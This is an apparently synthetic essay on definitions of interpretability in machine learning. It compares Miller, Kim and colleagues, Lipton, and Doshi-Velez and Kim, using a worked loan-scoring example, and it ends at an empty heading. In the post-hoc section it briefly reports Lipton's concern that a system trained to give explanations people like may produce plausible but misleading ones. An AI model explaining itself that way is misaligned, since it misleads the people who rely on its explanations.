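# Definitions of interpretability in machine learning: understanding, cause and decision

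## What a definition of interpretability has to settle

A machine learning model or method is interpretable to a person, roughly, if that person can make sense of it or its outputs. Researchers have made this idea more precise in different ways. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018, first circulated in 2017) adopts the most quoted definition, that interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. In 2016, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo had asked only whether a user can predict a method's results. A person can meet either of these standards without meeting the other.

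### Models, features and outputs

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that uses a set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. Training sets those numbers from data. After training, anyone with the parameters and an input could in principle calculate the model's prediction.

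Take an invented lender. Its model computes a score for each loan applicant:

score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments)

If the score is at least 4, the output is "approve"; otherwise it is "refuse". The numbers 2, 3 and 4 are the parameters. An applicant with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments scores 7 − 6 = 1, so the output is "refuse".

Income and missed payments are the model's input features. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, reserves the word "feature" for quantities that mean something to a person, such as annual income or a postcode, but not single pixels of an image. Other authors use it for anything a model takes in. The applicant's postcode is a feature in Leblanc's sense, but it is not an input to this lender's model. Miller uses "decision" for any output, whether a classification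 or a chosen action, so the refusal is a decision even if a loan officer can overrule it.

### Why people ask

People use many systems without asking for reasons, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give postal code sorting as an example in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*. They argue that people do without an explanation when errors have no serious consequences or when long use has shown that the system is good enough, and that they need one when the problem itself is incompletely specified. For example, a lender can measure how often a model predicts repayment correctly, but it may also want the model to be fair and have no complete way to express fairness as a quantity to optimise.

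Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretability to a similar gap, between the test score that training improves and the outcomes that matter once people use the model. Lipton's example is a model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted patients' risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive, and the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem.

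People affected by a model's decision have more practical reasons for wanting an explanation. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, stated in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give refused applicants specific reasons. Applicants can then try to improve their credit standing, or correct any wrong information the lender relied on.

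When a model is too complicated to read directly, researchers often use post-hoc methods, which they apply after training without changing the model. One method is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calculates in the same way as accuracy, except that the surrogate has to match the complex model's output instead of the true answer. Another method is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, the attributions measured from zero are the two terms of the sum, +7 for income and −6 for missed payments. With a more complicated model, attributions can leave out a lot. Leblanc borrows the analogy of an estate agent who tells a client that the price of a house came from the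 roof and the backyard, but never explains how either affected it.

### Four places to fill

Any definition of interpretability has to specify four things: an observer, what the observer must be able to do, what the observer must grasp, and the object to which that belongs, which may be one decision, a whole model or the data. Miller uses "understand", "cause" and "decision" for the last three. The table compares these choices with those of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo; Gambhir and colleagues; *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI); and *GFGE* (2026), a proposed common framework for explanation methods.

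| Definition | Observer | Must be able to | What must be grasped | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Khanna and Koyejo | a user | predict | the result | a method |
| Miller | an observer | understand | the cause | a decision |
| Stanford HAI | humans | understand | how the system arrives at its outputs | decisions or predictions |
| Gambhir and colleagues | left open | understand or approximate | the inner workings | a model |
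| *GFGE* | an observer | derive a meaningful understanding | left open | an event, representation, model or account |

The observer is the part of a definition that authors most often leave vague. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that we should always ask to whom a system is interpretable, and distinguish six roles. In their loan example, the lender or an outside developer creates the system, customer-facing staff operate it, and senior staff set the policy that turns its outputs into offers. The applicant is subject to the decision, earlier applicants supplied the training data, and a regulator or ombudsman may examine the system. These people want different things. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. Leblanc goes further and treats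 interpretability as an opinion, because two people can study the same model and form different ideas of how it works.

A definition of interpretability also has to settle what the observer must be able to do. Prediction is easier to check than understanding, because an experimenter can compare a person's guess directly with the model's output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) therefore defines understanding through prediction, so that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output correctly. Its motivating example is a linear classifier, much like the lender's model, and the proposal is plausible for such models. Anyone who knows the lender's formula can work out the result for every applicant and see what produced it. Doshi-Velez and Kim instead require the ability to explain or present, which is a task for the system or its makers more than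 for the observer.

The third place separates the result, the workings and the cause, which people often run together when they talk about "understanding the model". For the refused applicant, the result is "refuse" and the workings are the formula. The cause is harder to identify. On the counterfactual account that Miller reviews, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. The two missed payments pass this test, since without them the score would have been 7. Even one fewer would have been enough, because 7 − 3 = 4. But the income passes too, since at 50,000, with the same two missed payments, the score is 10 − 6 = 4 and the output is "approve". A refusal can therefore have more than one cause even when the model has only three parameters, and whoever explains the refusal has to choose which cause to give.

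The last place sets how much the observer must understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish knowing the patterns in a model generally from knowing the reasons for one decision, and their example of the latter is also a rejected loan application. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that the loan would have been approved without the missed payments. The applicant now knows a cause of this decision, but might well guess that a colleague who earns 60,000 and has also missed two payments would be refused. In fact, the colleague scores 12 − 6 = 6 and gets the loan. Some definitions also cover relationships in the data. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) includes knowledge about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model", a phrase quoted in the textbook chapter *Interpretability*. It helps to distinguish such relationships from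 causes, because in the pneumonia case the link between asthma and survival was in the data and the model learned it, but asthma did not protect anyone.

Definitions of explanation, as opposed to interpretability, often add a place for purpose. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) has variables for the information, the recipient, the thing to understand, the context and the goal. A definition of interpretability probably doesn't need a place for purpose, but purpose affects how people should fill the other four. For example, an applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what would change their result, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know whether the model uses a forbidden feature for any applicant.

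### Predicting well with the wrong cause

The refused applicant lives in the north district, and a neighbour thinks the lender refuses everyone from there and approves everyone else. The neighbour checks this theory against 100 past cases, and it matches the model's output in 95. This could easily happen if low incomes and missed payments were concentrated in the north. In effect, the neighbour has built a surrogate with 95 percent fidelity.

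The neighbour predicts well but is wrong about the cause. If the applicant had the same income and address but no missed payments, the score would be 7 and the output "approve", while the postcode rule would still give "refuse". If the applicant had the same missed payments but moved to the south, the rule would switch to "approve", while the score would stay at 1. An applicant who moved house because of the neighbour's theory would still be refused.

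Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a real dispute of this form. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary model, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can match the predictions by using race even if the original uses only age and criminal history. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin can argue only that it may not use race beyond those correlations. Whether or not COMPAS uses race, a surrogate can match every prediction and still use an input that the original doesn't. If the neighbour's rule had matched all 100 past cases, postcode would still have had no part in the calculation.

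In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions. The first is whether A correlates with B, the second is whether changing A changes B, and the third is whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Answering each one requires stronger evidence than answering the one before. The neighbour has a good answer to the first question and has treated it as an answer to the other two. Anyone can answer all three for the lender's model with pencil and paper. Joshi and colleagues write about large language models, where researchers often draw conclusions about causes from evidence of correlation.

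A defender of prediction can reply that the neighbour does not predict well, or predicts well only on favourable cases. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* describes a user who can predict the output "for arbitrary inputs", and the postcode rule fails as soon as someone varies postcode and missed payments separately. The reply is fair, but the argument then depends on which cases are tested. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit inside the model becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine Spanish word. A researcher could read the unit as detecting doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or as detecting men, which would not. The two readings agree on all data like the training data, so a test of prediction on such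 data would pass both, and only new kinds of input can separate them.

### Having every weight

The reverse case, in which a person has all the causal information about a model's calculation but cannot predict its answers, requires a much larger model. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its language model Kimi K3 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Weights are the parameters of a neural network, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Together with the input and the network's published design, they determine what the model computes, so a person who downloads them is missing no causal information about the calculation. But reading them at one per second, without sleep, would take nearly 89,000 years, and in practice the person could not predict a single answer. Running the model on a computer produces the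 answer, but the person then reads the result without having worked it out.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) makes the same observation about much smaller systems. Researchers know every weight and elementary operation in a network but still cannot meaningfully explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

The neighbour can pass a prediction test while being wrong about the cause. The owner of the weights fails that test, and it would be odd to say they understand the cause just because they have the file. Miller similarly argues that extracting a causal chain and showing it to a person is causal attribution but not necessarily explanation, and that for most AI models a lay user could not be expected to make sense of the chain in any form. A definition that requires understanding causes has to specify what understanding involves beyond having the causal facts.

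## Prediction, transparency and "understandable terms", 2016 to 2017

Three accounts of interpretability appeared in the year before Miller's survey began to circulate, and none required understanding the cause of a decision. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo needed a definition they could test in an experiment, and used one based on prediction. Lipton thought that researchers were using one word for several properties and tried to separate them. Doshi-Velez and Kim took a definition from a dictionary and concentrated on what should count as evidence that a system meets it. Been Kim co-wrote the first and third accounts.

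### Prototypes and criticisms

The prediction definition comes from work on summarising data. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, wanted to help people make sense of complex data sets. In their slides for the paper, they give the example of someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what they are like. Their method, MMD-critic, picks out a few typical examples, called prototypes. Because people tend to over-generalise from typical examples, it also picks out criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. When they ran it on photographs of two breeds of dog, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

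To choose prototypes, the method needs a measure of how similar two items are. Statisticians call such a measure a kernel and write it k(x, y). A common choice gives 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the items become more different. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses the kernel to measure how far a set of prototypes is from matching the data as a whole. For n data items x and m prototypes z, its square is

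MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity within the data, which stays the same whichever prototypes the method picks. The middle term brings the total down when the prototypes resemble the data, and the last term pushes it up when they resemble one another. Jitkrittum (2017), in a journal-club talk on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, labels these two effects relevancy and redundancy.

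Suppose that of ten dog photographs, four show a dog standing, four a dog lying down and two a dog in a costume. For simplicity, let k be 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 for any other pair. The average similarity within the data is (16 + 16 + 4)/100 = 0.36. With one standing and one lying dog as prototypes, MMD² is 0.36 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.06. Two standing dogs give 0.36 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.56, because the second duplicates the first. A standing dog and a costumed one give 0.36 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.26, because few of the photographs resemble the costumed dog. MMD-critic searches for the lowest value, so it would pick one standing and one lying dog.

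Trying every possible combination of prototypes would take far too long with a large data set, so the method adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces MMD² the most. For suitable kernels, this is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction.

The method finds criticisms with a related formula, the witness function:

witness(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

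The witness function at x is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. For a costumed dog it is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, and for a standing or lying dog it is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Items whose value is far from zero in either direction make good criticisms, so a costumed dog would come first. Another term favours criticisms that differ from one another, and in this example it would stop the method from choosing both costumed dogs. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* had already used the witness function to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its training data.

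### The pilot study

Kim and colleagues needed a measurable definition of interpretability to test whether these summaries help people. They called a method interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", and measured correctness by accuracy and efficiency by time. They offered this as the word's meaning "in this work", not as a general theory. They introduced it in their description of the experiment, and their slides put it under the heading of the pilot study.

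The experiment used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In each question, participants saw six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new image belonged to. Depending on which of four conditions applied, they saw all the images in each group (100 per species), a random selection, prototypes only, or prototypes with criticisms. The last three conditions used the same number of images, so including criticisms meant showing fewer prototypes.

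Every participant took part in every condition (a within-subject design), and the authors balanced the order so that practice would not favour any condition. The four participants, all men, answered 21 questions each. The first three were practice and did not count.

| What participants saw | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
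| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random examples | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

Random guessing among the six groups would be correct about 17 percent of the time. In a survey afterwards, participants preferred prototypes with criticisms to either the random examples or the full set. One wrote that this was less confusing than searching for hidden patterns in "a ton of images".

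These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people. The paper reports four participants, while the authors' slides give n = 3. Jitkrittum listed "only 3-4 human subjects" among the open questions. If each person's 18 scored questions covered all four conditions, that person answered only four or five in each. The standard deviations are also large, and the gap between 75 and 87.5 percent could easily be due to chance. The gap of about 30 points between the best condition and the random examples is more impressive, but it comes from the same few people. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and intended to run a larger one.

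Peer reviewers of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016) raised a different problem in reviews that NIPS published. One pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another observed that the method for selecting criticisms resembles existing techniques for finding outliers, and that the authors had not compared it with any of them. So even a much larger version of this study might show that unusual examples help without showing that MMD-critic is a good way to find them.

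The definition requires a user to predict both correctly and efficiently, but participants were most accurate with criticisms and fastest without them. Adding criticisms raised accuracy by 12.5 points and response time by about 20 seconds per question. The definition gives no way to decide which condition was more interpretable, and different users would probably decide differently. Someone sorting thousands of images might accept more errors to save time, while a doctor might not.

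### What the participants predicted

The task also doesn't quite fit the wording of the definition. MMD-critic's results are the prototypes and criticisms it selects, but participants didn't have to predict those. They predicted which group an image belonged to, and the correct answers came from the data set's labels rather than a classifier's decisions. The study therefore tested whether a summary of data helps people learn categories, and it provides no evidence about whether people can predict a trained model's output.

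Kim and colleagues turned MMD-critic into a classifier of handwritten digits by giving each new digit the label of the prototype it most resembled. It performed about as well as other methods of selecting prototypes, or better, but this was a separate test without human participants.

An earlier experiment came closer to the definition. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, asked 24 people to assign recipes to clusters from their ingredients alone. In one condition, participants saw the ingredients of a real, typical recipe for each cluster. In the other, they saw a list of each cluster's top ingredients, produced by latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical method. Across 384 questions, participants got 85.9 percent right with the typical recipes and 71.3 percent with the lists. Two people had worked out the correct answers by hand, and their answers matched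 the clusters that both methods had assigned, so a participant who answered correctly had also predicted the method's result.

That experiment is also a reason to measure prediction instead of asking people what they find clear. Participants did significantly better with the typical recipes and took about the same time, but expressed no significant preference for them, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference.

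Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition replaces understanding with success at a prediction task. It has no counterpart to "cause", and "the method's results" is broader than "decision", since a method can produce clusters or summaries as well as classifications. This breadth suited their purpose because a summary of data may involve no decision to explain. They also say they want users to construct "better mental models", so they seem to have regarded prediction more as a sign of understanding than as the whole of it. Mental models have since become part of the definition. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), which Kim co-wrote, proposes that a language model should keep track of what a user knows and use this to help the user form a better mental model of the language model over several turns of conversation.

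Later papers have tended to repeat the pilot's conclusion without giving the study's size. For example, *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which data human annotators should label, cites the study as evidence that criticisms are useful and reports that accuracy was highest with both kinds of example. It calls the study a pilot but omits the number of participants.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

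Lipton's paper appeared at a workshop in the summer of 2016, some months before the NIPS conference. Lipton objected that authors repeatedly called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined, rather than having an agreed definition that nobody had written down. Some authors meant transparency, which concerns how a model works, while others meant post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what people can learn from a model besides its predictions.

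Transparency can apply to a whole model, to its parts or to the procedure that trained it. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person given the input and the parameters can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The lender's model from the previous section is simulatable, since anyone can work out 2 × 3.5 − 3 × 2 = 1. People differ on what counts as reasonable time, but Lipton thinks human abilities are limited enough to keep those differences within a few orders of magnitude. People could therefore disagree about whether a model with a few hundred parameters is simulatable, but a model with 2.8 trillion almost certainly is not.

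However, even a large model's individual predictions can be easy to follow. A decision tree reaches each prediction through a series of questions, each of which depends on the answers so far. If every path has 20 yes-or-no questions, the tree has more than a million end points, so nobody could hold all of it in mind, but a person could follow it to any single prediction in a few minutes. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work each prediction requires. People's patience also varies widely. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a paper from the same workshop, mention one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050.

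Lipton calls transparency at the level of a model's parts "decomposability". A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The lender's model passes this test too, because people understand what income and missed payments are and can read the numbers 2 and 3 as how much each one matters. If the lender hid the names of its inputs by calling them V1 and V2, an outsider could still do the sum for any applicant but wouldn't know what it meant, so the model would still be simulatable but no longer decomposable.

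Finally, algorithmic transparency concerns training. With linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the lender's score does, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. In 2016 no one could give such a guarantee for deep neural networks, and Lipton wrote that researchers did not understand how the networks' training procedures worked. Algorithmic transparency might reassure an engineer who has to retrain a model automatically every night, but it wouldn't help a refused applicant.

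Later papers have kept Lipton's three terms but changed how they relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, nests them so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This order doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, as the example of the lender with the hidden names shows. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the term "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, which is a property of the finished model rather than of its training. A language model with published weights is arguably algorithmically transparent in this sense, although publishing the weights makes no difference under Lipton's definition.

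### Simulating and predicting

Simulatability resembles the prediction definition, and both include a time limit. A person who can step through a model's calculations can also predict its output for any input, but predicting the output does not require knowing the calculations. The neighbour with the postcode rule usually predicted the lender's decisions correctly without knowing any of the steps. Lipton requires the person to work through the model's own calculations, whereas Kim, Khanna and Koyejo accept any method of prediction.

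Simulatability therefore gives people much causal knowledge about the model, even though Lipton does not define it in terms of cause. Someone who can work through the lender's formula can change an input, redo the sum and see whether the decision changes. But the formula does not show whether missed payments cause people to default. Lipton discusses causality separately, as one of the things people hope to get from interpretable models. Training rewards a model for finding associations, but an unobserved factor may cause both of the things it associates. Lipton thinks one might hope, at most, that interpreting a model will suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. The revised journal version illustrates the problem with an image classifier trained on a data set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball and still be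 highly accurate on similar images.

### Why linear models are not always easier to understand

Many researchers assumed that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Lipton accepts this for algorithmic transparency but disputes it for simulatability and decomposability. A linear model with 10,000 inputs is harder to work through by hand than a neural network with 20 parameters. Long lists of rules and deep decision trees are also harder to work through than such a small network, so a model's type alone does not make it simulatable.

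The argument about decomposability depends on comparing models that perform about equally well. Neural networks can often work directly with words or pixels. A linear model may need inputs that engineers have heavily processed to do about as well on the same task, and its weights then apply to quantities that mean little to anyone. Lipton cites his own earlier work, in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with such inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly observe that a simple model trained on uninterpretable features is still uninterpretable.

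Even when the inputs are meaningful, people can misread the weights. Lipton describes a model that predicts the risk of flu from vaccination and other information. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. For example, with invented numbers, 80 of 100 old people have had the vaccine and 16 of these catch flu, as do 6 of the other 20. Of 100 young people, 20 have had the vaccine and 1 of these catches flu, as do 8 of the other 80. In both age groups, vaccinated people catch flu less often (20 percent against 30 among the old, and 5 against 10 among the young). But overall, 17 of the 100 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 14 of the 100 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old.

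A linear model whose only input is vaccination status would give it a weight of +3 percentage points. If the model also receives age, the weight becomes −7.5. Both models are small enough to simulate, and in both the weight accurately describes what the model does. But a reader who took the +3 as the effect of the vaccine would be badly wrong, and could not discover the error from the first model alone.

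None of this makes neural networks easy to understand. Lipton grants that linear models have the better record in the study of the natural world, but he knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so. He concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they mean and show that the model meets it.

### Interpretability after the fact

Lipton uses "post-hoc interpretability" to cover verbal explanations, pictures of what a model has learned, accounts of what matters near one particular input, and comparisons with similar cases. An explanation of the last kind might be that a system classified a tumour as malignant because the tumour looked very similar to certain others. These methods often don't show how the model works, but they may still provide useful information, and using them doesn't require giving up accuracy.

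This is the only sense in which Lipton thinks people are interpretable. No one can step through the calculations in a doctor's brain, and people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. In a follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton replies to critics who ask why machines should have to meet a standard that people do not. He answers that everyone asks other people for reasons, and that a conference speaker can explain how they expected submitting a paper to lead to a trip to California. People are neither transparent nor decomposable, but they can explain such things because they know a lot about how the world works.

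Ribeiro and colleagues argue for post-hoc methods on the grounds that a model simple enough for people to follow will be too simple for many tasks. To judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, for instance, a model has to handle a huge vocabulary and combinations such as "not bad", which no short list of rules will do accurately. They therefore leave the model as it is and fit a simple surrogate to its behaviour near one input. For the sentence "This is not bad", the surrogate for a neural network gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because the network's positive prediction depended on the two words together. They also say that a user's trust depends on how far the user can "understand and predict" a model's behaviour. Other authors would soon treat understanding and prediction as alternatives.

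Lipton is more wary, because a system that learns to produce explanations people like may learn to produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this with university admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised discrimination. In the journal version, he adds that researchers had avoided the question of what makes a verbal explanation correct, and sometimes just asked people which explanation they preferred. The recipe experiment shows one weakness of that approach, since its participants did not prefer the version that helped them more.

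### "Understandable terms"

Doshi-Velez and Kim started from Merriam-Webster's definition of "interpret" and defined interpretability in machine learning as being able to explain something to people, or present it to them, "in understandable terms". A later version of their paper, retitled *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), kept the same definition. It has remained popular, and authors still cited it in 2025 when they needed a general definition.

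The definition is incomplete by itself because it depends on what "explain" and "understandable" mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Some philosophers regard explanations as something like logical proofs, while others expect them to describe a mechanism. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose experiments to find out which explanations work for which tasks, without choosing between these views. They also do not distinguish between interpreting and explaining, though many later authors would want to.

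The definition does not mention decisions either, so it covers a system's general behaviour as well as single outputs. It also does not mention causes. Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality as a separate quality, alongside fairness, privacy and reliability, and say that a model has this quality if the change it predicts when something is altered would also occur in the real system. Interpretability is useful because it helps people check for such qualities. In the pneumonia case, a model that presented its rule about asthma in plain words would be interpretable by this definition, and a doctor who read the rule could see that asthma was unlikely to be protecting anyone. On Doshi-Velez and Kim's account, an explanation can be useful because it reveals a lack of causal structure.

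"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017) argues that the need for interpretability comes from incomplete problems, which it distinguishes from uncertain ones. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for it. They cannot do this when they have failed to write down part of what they want. For example, a clinical system may aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will take the treatment, and nobody can list every situation that might lead a self-driving car to crash. Scientists want knowledge but have no complete way of stating what that is. Sometimes each goal is clear but the trade-off is not, as when a system has to balance privacy against accurate predictions.

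Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for well-tried systems extends to aircraft collision avoidance, where errors could be fatal. The exemption seems sensible but may be hard to apply, because people have to know a problem quite well before they can tell whether its specification is complete. The pneumonia model, for example, did well on past patients, and a hospital that judged it by that record might have decided it needed no explanation.

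### Three levels of evidence

The more original part of Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper is about testing. They thought researchers relied too much on a feeling that "you'll know it when you see it". Some declared that a type of model, such as decision trees or linear models with few inputs, was interpretable, and then competed to build the best model of that type. This gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, or to tell whether either helps anybody.

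Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation involves real users and real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors with diagnosis, researchers should test whether doctors make better diagnoses with its explanations, and compare its explanations with ones written by people. This is the most direct evidence and the most expensive to collect. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is good, though they also allow it for methods at an early stage and when experiments on people would be unethical.

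For human-grounded evaluation, they suggest three kinds of experiment. In the simplest, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. Given the lender's formula and an applicant with an income of 50,000 and one missed payment, they should answer "approve", because 10 − 3 = 7. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and say what change to the input would change it. For the applicant whom the lender refused in the previous section, one correct answer is one fewer missed payment.

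Forward simulation is close to the prediction definition, but it specifies that the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is mistaken. If the lender's model approves someone who will never repay, the participant should still say "approve". The 2016 pilot scored participants against the true group of each image, so it would not count as forward simulation. Many later experiments on whether people can predict models have used forward simulation tasks.

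Counterfactual simulation tests whether people know which changes would make a difference to the model's output. This is causal knowledge about the model, and people can do well at forward simulation without it. The neighbour with the postcode rule would do well at forward simulation on typical applicants but, if asked how a refused applicant from the north could get a loan, would wrongly say "move south". Doshi-Velez and Kim list counterfactual simulation as just one more kind of experiment, but it is the closest thing in the three proposals to a test of whether someone understands the cause of a decision.

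The authors hoped that the three levels would eventually inform one another. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a score in each cell for how well the method helped people with the task. Statistical analysis of the table could reveal what makes tasks or methods alike. They guessed that relevant factors would include how much time users have, how expert they are, and how many pieces of information an explanation contains. Filling in even one cell requires an experiment in a real application, so they suggested first exploring these guesses with cheaper tests on simplified tasks.

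Researchers seem to have rarely run such experiments. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 reported a human study, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254. In some of the other 109, researchers said their method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

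The true share is probably higher, since the team did not read the remaining 18,001 papers, some of which may describe a human study without using the search terms. An earlier survey that they cite found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had involved users. But Suh and colleagues also found weaknesses in the human studies they identified. Thirteen of the 128 did not give the number of participants, several relied on two or three experts, and many did little more than ask whether people found the method explainable.

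Kim and colleagues tested prototypes on a handful of people in 2016. Prototypes are now common in medical imaging, but the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) found only two tests with people there. One involved a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first on their own, then with a model's predictions, and then with its explanations as well. The survey recommends this kind of comparison, which shows whether explanations help people more than predictions alone. It also recommends removing a prototype to see whether the model's prediction changes, and a prototype could pass either test but fail the other.

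## Miller defines interpretability by the cause of a decision, 2017 to 2019

In June 2017, a few months after Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, circulated a long survey of how people explain things to one another. It drew on more than 200 papers by philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists. Miller defined interpretability in only one sentence, but much of the rest of the survey helps to show what "cause" means in that definition. Miller thought AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that research on people could correct those intuitions.

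### The reading list

Miller had some evidence for this complaint. In *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed an argument from Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who design it for themselves instead of its users. Miller's team feared that AI researchers would do the same with explanations. To check, they scored the papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked other people to suggest papers, but the team suggested none, so its argument could not have influenced the list.

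The list had 23 papers on 16 May 2017. The team left out one, a review of psychological research on explanation, because it was the kind of work they wanted AI researchers to read. They judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic. They gave each paper a score of 1 if it cited at least one behavioural study of how people explain things, and 2 if it also described an algorithm derived from such research. They scored separately whether the paper evaluated its own method with data from people.

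Of the 17 on-topic papers, 11 cited no research on human explanation, four cited some and one built on it. The team could not find a copy of the remaining paper's reference. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with no method to evaluate, and only four of the other 14 used behavioural data. The scores for individual papers also show that no on-topic paper both cited research on human explanation and used behavioural data, though the team did not remark on this. Another paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested its method on people but cited none of the research, while Doshi-Velez and Kim cited some but had no method to test.

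Miller's team wrote that four of the papers cited relevant research, but their table lists five, including the one that built on it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter report in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) that none of the papers used such research. The criterion was strict, since a paper that cited only philosophers would have scored 0. Miller's team called the survey illustrative, and 22 papers are too few to describe a field. But the much larger count by Suh and colleagues suggests that Miller's team were right about how rarely researchers tested explanations on people.

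### The definition and its origin

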